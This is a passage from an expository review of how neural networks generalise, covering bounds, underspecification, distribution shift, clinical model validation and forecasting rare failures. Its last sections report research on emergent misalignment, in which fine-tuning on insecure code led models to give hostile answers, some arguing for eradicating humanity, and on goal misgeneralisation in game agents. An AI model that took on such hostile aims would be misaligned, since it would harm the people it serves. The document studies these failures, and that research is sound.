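Valle-Pérez and colleagues turned this preference into a PAC-Bayes bound. Let P be the probability that random weights label all n training examples correctly, which statisticians call the marginal likelihood. If ε is the average population error of random networks that do so, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

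−ln(1 − ε) ≤ ( ln(1/P) + ln(2n/δ) ) / (n − 1)

Suppose there are 10,000 examples in two classes and δ = 0.05. If P is e^(−1,000), the right-hand side is 1,012.9/9,999, or 0.101, and the error is at most 9.6%. If the labels are random and P is about 2^(−10,000), the bound is about 50%, which is the true error for random labels. The classical bounds for a large network were well above 100% whatever the labels.

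P is far too small to measure by sampling, so researchers estimate it by treating the network as infinitely wide. Its random outputs then follow a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions that a kernel describes completely.

Zhang and Louis tested this bound on two-class versions of MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, and it ranked them in the correct order of difficulty. It also tracked how fast the error on each fell with more data, and it rose smoothly as the researchers corrupted more labels. The PAC-Bayes measure based on trained weights had done neither reliably. This is good evidence that much of the difference in difficulty between data sets comes from how well each fits a network's preferences before training.

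The bound does not depend on the optimiser, learning rate or training time, so it cannot explain why one training method works better than another. Zhang and Louis acknowledge that the estimate also leaves out feature learning and may be poor for networks trained with heavy data augmentation, and that the guarantee covers a randomly drawn function, which may differ from the network actually used.

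### Whether existing theory is enough

Wilson argues that a soft preference for simple solutions, together with PAC-Bayes theory, already explains overparameterisation, benign overfitting and double descent. He concludes that understanding deep learning has never required rethinking generalisation.

Wilson's main example is a polynomial with a penalty of γ^j × wⱼ² on the coefficient of x^j, where γ is above 1. With γ = 2, a coefficient of 1 adds a penalty of 2 for x and 1,024 for x^10. If the data lie on a line, the fit with the smallest penalty is that line, but the polynomial can still use its higher powers if the data require them. A polynomial of order 150 with such a penalty fitted simple patterns sensibly and could also fit pure noise. In another test on three regression problems, a penalised polynomial of order 15 did at least as well as an ordinary one of order 2 or 15 at every training-set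 size. He also reports that a Gaussian process reproduces the results of training on partly wrong CIFAR-10 labels.

These examples convincingly show that none of the three phenomena is specific to neural networks. They are less convincing as an explanation of networks, because Wilson chose the polynomial's preference himself, while a network's preference and its origin have to be discovered. He acknowledges that it is an open question why larger networks seem to have a stronger preference for compressible solutions. He also thinks that networks' ability to learn features, and the success of one design on many kinds of data, are relatively distinctive and not fully understood.

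The bounds he relies on have problems too. He cites an upper limit of 16.6% on the CIFAR-10 error, but that result used a prior trained on part of the data. Zhang and Louis examined compression bounds of this type and found that much of the bound came from the large training error of the compressed network. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the complexity term hardly changed as the training set grew. They argue that such a bound mostly measures the quality of the compression.

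Kawaguchi and colleagues object that low complexity may not be necessary for a small generalisation gap, and their objection applies here too. The theory also doesn't predict which networks will generalise until someone has trained and compressed them. Wilson would reply that a good explanation only needs to identify what the successful networks have in common. That seems fair for explaining why generalisation is possible, but not for explaining why training achieves it.

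### A mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues agree that networks tend to learn simple functions, but want to know how training produces this tendency. They believe a theory is emerging that would predict the average behaviour of training, much as physics predicts the behaviour of a gas without following each molecule. They call this theory learning mechanics and point to five kinds of evidence for it: solvable models, limits such as infinite width, simple empirical laws, theories of training settings, and behaviour that many different networks share.

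One solvable model is the deep linear network, which multiplies its input by several weight matrices with no non-linear function between them. In the simplest case it has two weights, and their product p has to reach a target s. If the weights start equal and training takes very small steps, p changes at the rate 2p(s − p). Starting from 0.001, p takes 1.0 units of time to get halfway to a target of 4, 3.5 units for a target of 1 and 23 units for a target of 0.1. Larger networks of this kind can split into many such pairs, so they learn strong patterns long before weak ones, which may be mostly noise. This may partly explain the observation by Arpit and colleagues that networks learn patterns before exceptions.

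The theory has also made successful predictions for ordinary networks. When a network trains with learning rate η and uses the full data set for every step, the loss's curvature in its most curved direction typically rises to about 2/η and stays there. Near the bottom of a bowl with curvature c, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηc, so once c exceeds 2/η, each step overshoots and ends farther from the bottom than it began. Later work explained why training usually stabilises at that point instead of breaking down. Another branch of the theory shows how to scale a network so that the best learning rate for a small version also works for a large one.

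These results support the claim that training follows regular laws. But most concern how training proceeds or how to choose settings, and the only detailed formulas for test error on real data come from kernel models that leave out feature learning. Simon and colleagues accept that no general model is nonlinear in both its weights and its inputs, and that nobody has found a precise measure of complexity that training minimises. A theory of test error would also need to describe the structure in natural data, which they list as another open problem.

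Simon and colleagues also discuss the objection that researchers have been trying for decades and would have found such a theory by now. They answer that large, successful networks are recent, experiments on them are cheap and precise, and many more people now work on the problem. Another objection is that solvable models are far simpler than language models. They reply that a theory of one part, such as the learning rate, is already useful. Both replies are reasonable grounds for continuing the work, but neither shows that the theory will eventually explain test error. Predicting a scaling exponent from the data and the network's design before training would be much stronger evidence, and Simon and colleagues call this a decisive test for any theory of scaling laws.

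## Models that score alike and behave differently when inputs change

The bounds and error formulas so far apply to new examples from the same source as the training data. They don't limit errors on inputs from other sources, because several rules may fit the training data and agree on nearly all inputs from the training source, but disagree on inputs from elsewhere.

Suppose a company trains two spam filters on mail in which nearly all emails with links come from unknown senders, and nearly all emails from unknown senders contain links. One filter learns to mark emails from unknown senders as spam, and the other learns to mark emails with links. If the filters disagree on only 0.1% of this mail, their true error rates on it differ by at most 0.1 percentage points, too little to detect with 10,000 test emails. The next year, staff start sharing documents by link, and 40% of the mail has a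 link and a known sender. The link filter marks all of those emails as spam, while the sender filter marks none.

A tight bound for either filter would have been correct for the old mail. Some bounds do cover a change of source. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, describe the usual form:

|accuracy on old data − accuracy on new data| ≤ distance between the two sources

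One such distance is total variation, the largest difference between the two sources' probabilities for the same set of examples. In the email example it is about 0.4. A filter that is 98% accurate on the old mail could therefore be anywhere from 58% to 100% accurate on the new mail, and the bound is the same for both filters.

### Copies that differ only by chance

A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, distinguish this from cases where a misleading feature improves accuracy on the training source, so any well-trained model will use it. In an underspecified problem, a sound rule would score just as well, but nothing in the training data favours it.

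A simple example is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, and only that rate can be estimated from the case counts. The rate is 0.2 per day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.7 and D = 2. Both versions fit the early counts, but the first predicts that 30% of the population will be infectious at the peak, and the second predicts less than 5%.

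D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same problem in image networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet with different random seeds, and fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million images. They tested all the copies on strongly corrupted ImageNet photographs and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives the average accuracy ± the standard deviation between copies.

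| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet test | 75.9% ± 0.1 | 86.2% ± 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% ± 2.4 | 55.5% ± 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% ± 0.8 | 46.2% ± 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% ± 0.7 | 51.5% ± 0.8 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% ± 0.3 | 72.3% ± 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% ± 0.2 | 52.0% ± 0.5 |

With 50,000 test images, chance alone would give accuracy a standard deviation of at most about 0.2 percentage points. Chance could therefore explain the differences on the ordinary test, but not those on pixelated images. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary test was also a poor predictor of its accuracy on corrupted images.

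Linear models, like neural networks, can be underspecified. The researchers built 1,000 linear predictors of eye pressure, each using a different selection from groups of nearly interchangeable genetic variants. The predictors did about equally well on British test data, but their scores on that data had a correlation of only 0.135 with their performance on people from other backgrounds.

### One hundred copies of BERT

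The differences between copies can be much larger. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a pretrained language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples.

On held-out examples from the training source, MNLI, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies agreed on an average of 93.1% of answers. The copies differed much more on HANS, a test designed to catch models that rely on shallow rules. One such rule is to answer "yes" whenever all the words of the second sentence occur in the first. It fails on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs of this kind, the copies scored between 0% and 66%, compared with 50% for guessing.

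*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up study of the same 100 copies. The copies that took account of sentence structure lay in a different low-loss region of the weight space from those that relied on shared words. Copies in both regions fit the training data about equally well.

Differences between seeds on an ordinary test often mean much less. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports on 1,000 copies of BERT-base fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases. Their test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimated standard deviation of their population error was only 0.21. For BERT-large, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of the variation between its copies reflected differences in population error.

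### A line between old and new accuracy

Despite these results, accuracy on new kinds of data often follows a simple pattern across many different models. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest neighbours to large networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on data from the old source against its accuracy on data from a new one. They rescaled both axes with Φ⁻¹, the function used to describe the drop in accuracy on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test.

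The points lay close to a straight line for most pairs of sources. The line accounted for 99.5% of the variation among 1,060 models on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test, and for 98.4% of the variation on satellite photographs from later years. Changing a model's size, settings, training length or number of training examples moved it along the line but rarely off it.

The researchers derived such a line for a simple artificial case. Two classes have normally distributed features with opposite means, and the classifier is linear. In the new data, the distance between the means is multiplied by α and the spread by γ, and the means also move in a random direction. In high dimensions, that direction is almost perpendicular to the weights of any classifier chosen without knowledge of it, so the movement has little effect. This gives

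Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy)

With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, accuracy falls from 80% to 72%, from 95% to 88%, and from 99% to 95%. This result depends on the change being unrelated to what the classifier has learned. That condition fails, for example, when a spam filter relies on links and the meaning of links changes.

Some simple changes break the pattern. When Miller and colleagues added independent noise to every pixel of the CIFAR-10 images, the line accounted for only 44% of the variation. When the noise had the same correlations between pixels as real images, the line accounted for 93%. The worst case was Camelyon17, where the task is to recognise tumours in tissue images from a hospital left out of training. Models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one.

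### When the better model does worse

Accuracy on old and new inputs can also move in opposite directions. If most training photographs of cows show grass and most photographs of camels show sand, a model can use the background as a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer only in some settings. Relying more on the background improves the model's accuracy on similar photographs but reduces it on photographs of cows in the desert.

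In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) retrained the last layer of ten pretrained networks on Camelyon17, using ten seeds for each network and one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, the versions that did better on the hospitals in the training data did worse on the new hospital. The pattern was clearer when they trained extra versions that had to use different features. It disappeared when they plotted all ten networks together after the same number of passes, which may explain why earlier studies had missed it. Four of five further data sets also showed the pattern to some extent. In such cases, choosing the model with the best ordinary validation score rejects the models that would do best on the new data.

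Fitting wrong labels can also reverse the relationship between accuracy on the old data and accuracy on the new. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) describes experiments on satellite photographs and on Colored MNIST, where the colour of a digit helps to predict its label. Networks that were more accurate on the old data were also more accurate on the new data when few labels were wrong, but less accurate when enough labels were wrong. On the satellite photographs, the positive relationship remained if the researchers stopped training before the networks had fitted the wrong labels.

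### Whether the benchmarks test for shortcuts

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that flaws in the benchmarks explain the frequent straight lines, which some researchers had taken as evidence that harmful shortcuts are rare. They derived conditions under which a change of source reveals reliance on a shortcut, and showed that the positive line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading benchmarks they examined still have the line, so those benchmarks are poor tests of whether a method avoids shortcuts.

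This is a good objection to using these benchmarks to certify robustness. But it doesn't show that harmful shortcuts are common, since we can't estimate how often ordinary training fails in practice from tests chosen because it fails on them. The benchmarks with a line also remain useful for anyone whose new data differ in similar ways.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for failures that an average conceals by searching the new data for examples that the better models tended to get wrong. They found subsets, sometimes more than half of the new test set, on which higher accuracy on the old data predicted lower accuracy. In MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, one of the researchers says that the best model on average could be the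 worst for 6% to 75% of the new data. Such a search would find some of these examples by chance, so the size of a subset is weak evidence by itself. Some of the subsets also corresponded to recognisable groups, such as patients with particular conditions, which is more persuasive.

### Plain training against specialised methods

Researchers have proposed many methods for domain generalisation, which means training on several sources and predicting on one that was left out. In PACS, the sources are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Plain training pools the training sources and minimises the average loss. Most specialised methods add a term to this loss that discourages the network from using features whose relationship to the answer differs between sources.

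*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed to compare methods for generalising to new data sources under equal conditions on seven datasets. Carefully tuned plain training matched the state of the art on all seven. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also argued that a method must specify how to choose its settings, because tuning on data from the source left out of training would use information that a real user lacks.

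Plain training sometimes matched the specialised methods on tests where they all did badly. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that plain training scored 98.0% on rotated digits but only 46.1% on wildlife photographs from new locations. The paper also used a version of Colored MNIST in which colour agrees with the label for 90% of digits in one training source and 80% in the other, but only 10% in the test source. Plain training scored 21.1%, and thirteen specialised methods scored between 20.3% and 27.6%. All fourteen scored below the 50% expected from random guessing, so they had learned to rely on colour, even though its reliability differed between the training sources. The paper's own method reached 59.9%.

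Newer methods have made modest gains on ordinary photographs and drawings. In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), plain training averaged 83.8% on PACS, two older specialised methods about 81%, and the best newer one 87.3%. But plain training reached 85.5% on PACS in the 2022 paper, so about half of the apparent improvement could come from differences in how well the baseline was tuned.

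Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, attribute the mixed results to model complexity. They prove a bound on error for unseen sources that includes the Rademacher complexity of the model class, and argue that specialised methods help mainly when they limit complexity by a suitable amount. They recommend plain training with regularisation, with its strength chosen by leaving out one training source at a time. This is sensible and takes little compute, but it can't detect a shortcut that works in every training source.

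No method has clearly done best on tests for shortcuts either. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found that the best methods on one benchmark often did poorly on another. They advise users to rely on the benchmark most similar to their own problem. Correcting a known shortcut usually lowers average accuracy, and it may leave other shortcuts in place, according to *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024).

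### The coin at the end of the level

An agent trained by reinforcement learning can keep its skills in a new setting but use them for the wrong purpose. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with the platform game CoinRun. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, and the agent was rewarded only for reaching it. When the researchers placed the coin at random, the agent still avoided obstacles and enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

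An agent that runs to the coin and one that runs to the right get the same reward on every training level, because the coin is always at the right-hand end. Training scores therefore can't be used to tell which rule an agent has learned. Neither can scores on held-out levels from the same generator, however many are used, since those levels also have the coin at the right-hand end. The levels have to vary in the feature that distinguishes the rules, which here is the coin's position. When the coin was placed randomly in 2% of the training levels, agents missed it much less often.

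How much variety an agent needs in training depends on the game. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that placing the coins anywhere in the last fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues varied the position of the cheese within the upper right corner. The agent kept heading for that corner until the cheese's possible positions covered quite a large region.

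Even after seeing an agent fail, we can't be sure which rule it has learned. The CoinRun agent might have been running towards the wall at the end of the level rather than to the right. When researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it in all 114 attempts that reached it. Yet the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, so it had learned a different rule from the part that chooses actions.

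In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. When the researchers then offered it a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89% of the time. Training had not determined whether colour or shape mattered, so the preference for colour came from the inductive bias of the network and the algorithm. The researchers call these failures goal misgeneralisation, but "goal" here means only what the agent's behaviour appears to aim at.

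### Longer inputs

Inputs can also change by becoming longer. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, might train on sums of numbers with up to 20 digits and then have to add numbers with 50. The usual method of carrying digits fits the training sums, but so do rules that work only up to 20 digits. One reason transformers can fail on the longer sums is that many have a separate set of learned weights for each position in the input, and training never adjusts the weights for positions that no training example reaches.

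Sean McLeish and colleagues addressed this in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (2024) by marking each digit with its place within its number. After training on numbers of up to 20 digits, their networks added 100-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024), Yongchao Zhou and colleagues trained networks that could add numbers 2.5 times as long as those in training, given a suitable format for the sums and encoding of positions. However, success varied greatly with the random starting weights and the order of the training examples, as it had for the copies of BERT on HANS.

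Another approach gradually lengthens the training examples. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), Nayoung Lee and colleagues had a network solve slightly longer sums than it had trained on, then trained it on its own answers. Repeating this process took the network from 10-digit to 100-digit addition.

Success also depends on the task. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), Hattie Zhou and colleagues proposed that transformers tend to handle longer inputs if a short program of operations they can easily perform solves the task at every length. This would fit the general preference for simple functions. By contrast, *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) notes growing evidence that model size and the number of training examples often don't determine whether a network succeeds on longer inputs.

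*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) proves that two transformers with limited numerical precision that agree on all inputs up to some length must agree at every length. The proof treats the networks as machines with finitely many internal states, and the inputs must be long enough to reach all of those states. That length can be large, since a machine that answers "yes" only when the input length is a multiple of 100 agrees with one that always answers "no" on every input of 1 to 99 symbols. The result also assumes a perfect fit on all inputs up to the required length, and with two symbols and a length of 50 there are over two quadrillion such inputs. The paper also derives bounds for samples, and its subtitle gives the practical lesson that a few long strings can be more useful than many short ones.

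### What scale and broad pretraining change

Larger models with broader training data do much better on many kinds of changed input. BiT was 10 points more accurate than ResNet-50 on the ordinary ImageNet test and 26 points more accurate on ObjectNet. Miller and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet raised accuracy on both old and new data. For CIFAR-10 and satellite photographs, pretrained models showed the same linear relationship between accuracy on old and new data as the other models did. For wildlife photographs from new cameras, they showed a different linear relationship, perhaps because ImageNet contains a wider range of viewpoints.

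Some of the apparent progress in domain generalisation may come from test images that resemble the training data. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) examines CLIP, a model trained on a very large number of captioned images. CLIP scores highly on the standard domain-generalisation benchmarks without training on them, and the paper suggests that CLIP's pretraining data may have included the test images or similar ones. Sketches and cartoons are not new to such a model. CLIP is still useful for classifying sketches, but its scores give little information about how well it handles inputs that are rare in its pretraining data.

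Models with broad pretraining still fail when inputs change. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports that text classifiers built on large language models lost accuracy on data sets left out of training, and that seven standard remedies did not close the gap. Increasing model size alone often doesn't help with longer inputs either. Broad pretraining therefore seems to reduce these failures mostly by making more kinds of input familiar, and less by helping models learn the intended rule when the training data fit more than one.

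Measuring how much copies of today's largest models would differ is harder, because it requires pretraining the same model several times. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained five copies of BERT-large, a model with 340 million parameters, and fine-tuned each one 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. The 100 resulting models all had test scores between 0.87 and 0.90, but the correlation between their gender associations for professions and the share of women in those professions ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Part of this variation came from the random seed used in pretraining.

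## What can be predicted about a system in use

A system in use receives far more inputs than any test contains. Even if these inputs come from the same source as the test data, a failure too rare to appear in testing can happen every day once millions of people use the system.

### What a failure-free test allows

If a system fails on a share p of inputs, the probability that it completes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, so after 10,000 trials with no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. Hoeffding's inequality, which is conservative for rare errors, gives a looser bound of 1.2%.

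At ten million uses a day, a failure rate of 0.03% means 3,000 failures a day. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, we would need about 30 million trials without a failure. If the true rate is one in 100,000, a test of 10,000 trials has a 90% chance of finding no failures, and users will encounter about 100 a day.

The trials also have to be independent. Suppose a company tests a chatbot with 100 prompts and samples 100 answers to each. If some prompts always cause a failure and the rest never do, the repeated answers add no information. The test then amounts to 100 trials, and up to 3% of prompts could cause failures.

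### Forecasting from near-failures

A language model usually samples its answers at random, so a prompt that produced a safe answer in a test may produce a harmful one later. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this randomness to learn more from a test with no failures. They measure each prompt's elicitation probability, the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They then estimate how high this probability will be for the worst prompt in a much larger set.

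Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that for large n

−ln Q(n) ≈ C · n^(−c)

Jones and colleagues fit the constants C and c to the ten highest probabilities in the test. If the fitted probabilities are one in a million for the worst prompt in 100 and one in 10,000 for the worst in 1,000, −ln Q falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. It falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in n, so the forecast is 0.2% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000.

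They tested the method on Claude models with prompts asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, fitting a bell curve to the results for all the sampled prompts, was too low 72% of the time. But the better method's average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of its misses must have been very large.

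In most of these experiments, the researchers calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes little compute but ignores other wordings. In a smaller experiment, they sampled whole answers and checked them for a key term. There, in 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

The forecast depends on test prompts and later prompts coming from the same source, but people who want harmful answers may change their prompts until something works. The largest extrapolation in the study was about three orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of prompts with only slightly more extrapolation. But going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is six orders of magnitude, and nobody has checked a forecast over that range. The method also works only for behaviours that someone has thought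 to measure.

### A sepsis model in hospitals

Hospitals provide some of the best evidence on how models perform in use, because they eventually record what happened to each patient. Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital record software, sells a model that estimates every 15 minutes whether a patient is developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Studies of such models usually report the AUROC, which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUROC of 1.

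Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Andrew Wong and colleagues, 2021) found an AUROC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model raised an alert for 18% of patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

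Much of the difference came from how each side defined sepsis. University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic identified cases from billing codes and counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and excluded scores calculated after a clinician had intervened. One of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to hospitals or patients. A larger test set with Epic's definition would have given a more precise estimate, but still of performance on the wrong outcome.

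The first sepsis model was not the only one to fall short of Epic's figures. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined 22 studies of Epic's models. The table gives AUROCs for the five models with more than one study.

| What the model predicts | Epic's figure | Combined figure from outside studies | Range in those studies |
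|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 |
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 |

Epic's figure for deterioration was accurate on average, but the results ranged widely. Some of the lowest values come from special groups, such as patients with COVID-19, though the sepsis model's whole range comes from general inpatients. A hospital therefore can't rely on the average from other hospitals, even if the studies behind it are good.

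### The revised sepsis model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses boosted trees instead of a linear formula, and each hospital can fine-tune it on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it at four health systems, over 227,091 hospital visits after the model went into use. Epic's own figures for this version were 0.83 to 0.86. The last two columns below use the alert threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases at each site.

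| Health system | AUROC | Visits with sepsis | Threshold score | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 6.4% | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 3.5% | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 1.8% | 35 | 20% |

The developer's figures were close to the hospitals' results this time, and the new version did better than the old one at every site. But all four hospital systems had fine-tuned the new version on local data, so the study can't separate the effect of fine-tuning from the effect of the new design.

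Even so, a good AUROC did not guarantee useful alerts. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but four out of five patients flagged there did not have sepsis. The model flags 4% of patients without sepsis, and sepsis is so rare at MetroHealth that these false alarms outnumber the true cases. A hospital that copied its threshold from another site could also miss many more cases, or raise many more alarms, than it expected.

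The AUROC also depends on what counts as one prediction. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) studied the new version on 31,951 hospital stays. The AUROC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score before sepsis began, but 0.62 when they counted every score separately. Clinicians see the scores as they arrive and don't know which will be the highest, so 0.86 may overstate how useful the model is to them.

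### Medical images at new hospitals

Models that read medical images also tend to do worse at new sites. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 86 published algorithms that had been tested on both the developers' own data and outside data. Performance, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, was lower on the outside data for 70 of them, by at least 0.05 for 42 and by at least 0.10 for 21. No characteristic of the studies predicted the size of the drop. The review could include only algorithms that someone had tested on outside data, and the rest may do worse or better.

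*Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) found a median fall in AUROC of about 0.03 across only six studies. In one of these, a program that detects neck fractures still found about 85% of them in a group of older patients, but the share of patients without fractures that it correctly cleared fell from 94% to 70%.

Performance is therefore likely to drop at new sites, but the size of the drop is hard to predict. The most reliable remedy is to test the model on local patients before relying on it, as both Patel and colleagues and the 2026 sepsis study recommend.

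### Loss, benchmark averages and single abilities

Before paying to train a larger language model, developers also want to know what it will be able to do. The overall loss is the easiest quantity to forecast, and OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss accurately from much smaller models. Test scores are harder to predict. In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), David Owen of the research group Epoch AI extrapolated test scores to models trained with ten times as much computing power. His forecasts of the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks, had an average error of 6 percentage points, compared with 18 points for individual tasks.

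The loss averages over an enormous number of tokens, so a sudden improvement on a few of them hardly changes it. An average over many tasks is less smooth, but errors in opposite directions still partly cancel. A score on one task has no such protection, and it can also rise steeply when the underlying skill improves gradually. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model must get all of them right:

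| Accuracy on each step | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many apparently sudden abilities result from all-or-nothing scoring. When they used scores that give partial credit instead, many of the jumps became gradual. Partial-credit scores help researchers who can measure the separate steps, but users usually need the whole answer to be right, which the all-or-nothing score still measures best.

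A trend can also reverse. GPT-4's technical report describes a task called Hindsight Neglect, in which a model must judge whether a bet was wise given the odds, whatever its outcome. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse on the task, but GPT-4 did very well. So although forecasts of single abilities are much better than guesses on average, a developer can't count on any one of them.

### Broad changes from narrow training

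These forecasts cover only quantities that someone has chosen to measure, and training can change other behaviour too. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws without warning the user. Afterwards the model sometimes gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, and in some answers it argued for eradicating humanity.

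*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original study found such answers 20% of the time on eight questions, which the researchers had selected because the answers were interesting. The rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

In the original study, fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect, so fine-tuning on code in general was not the cause. Fine-tuning on the same flawed code also did not produce it when the user requested the code for a computer security class. This suggested that the apparent intent behind the code mattered, and not just the code. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a later study of open models in which the classroom version did raise the rate of misaligned answers above the original model's.

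Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues report in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that experts surveyed before publication found the result highly surprising.

### How common the effect is

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models. They asked each model to complete 240 neutral sentences and had another language model score the completions from 0 to 10. To separate the effect of the flawed code from that of fine-tuning in general, they subtracted the result for flawed code from the result for secure code. They ran everything twice with different random seeds.

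| Model | Parameters | Lost points, first seed | Lost points, second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |
| Seven others | 4 to 120 billion | no consistent effect | no consistent effect |

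The effect reappeared in GPT-4o, but only two of the open models showed it with both seeds. Larger models tended to lose more points (a correlation of 0.67). The differences between seeds are another example of underspecification, although two runs per model are too few to measure how large such differences usually are.

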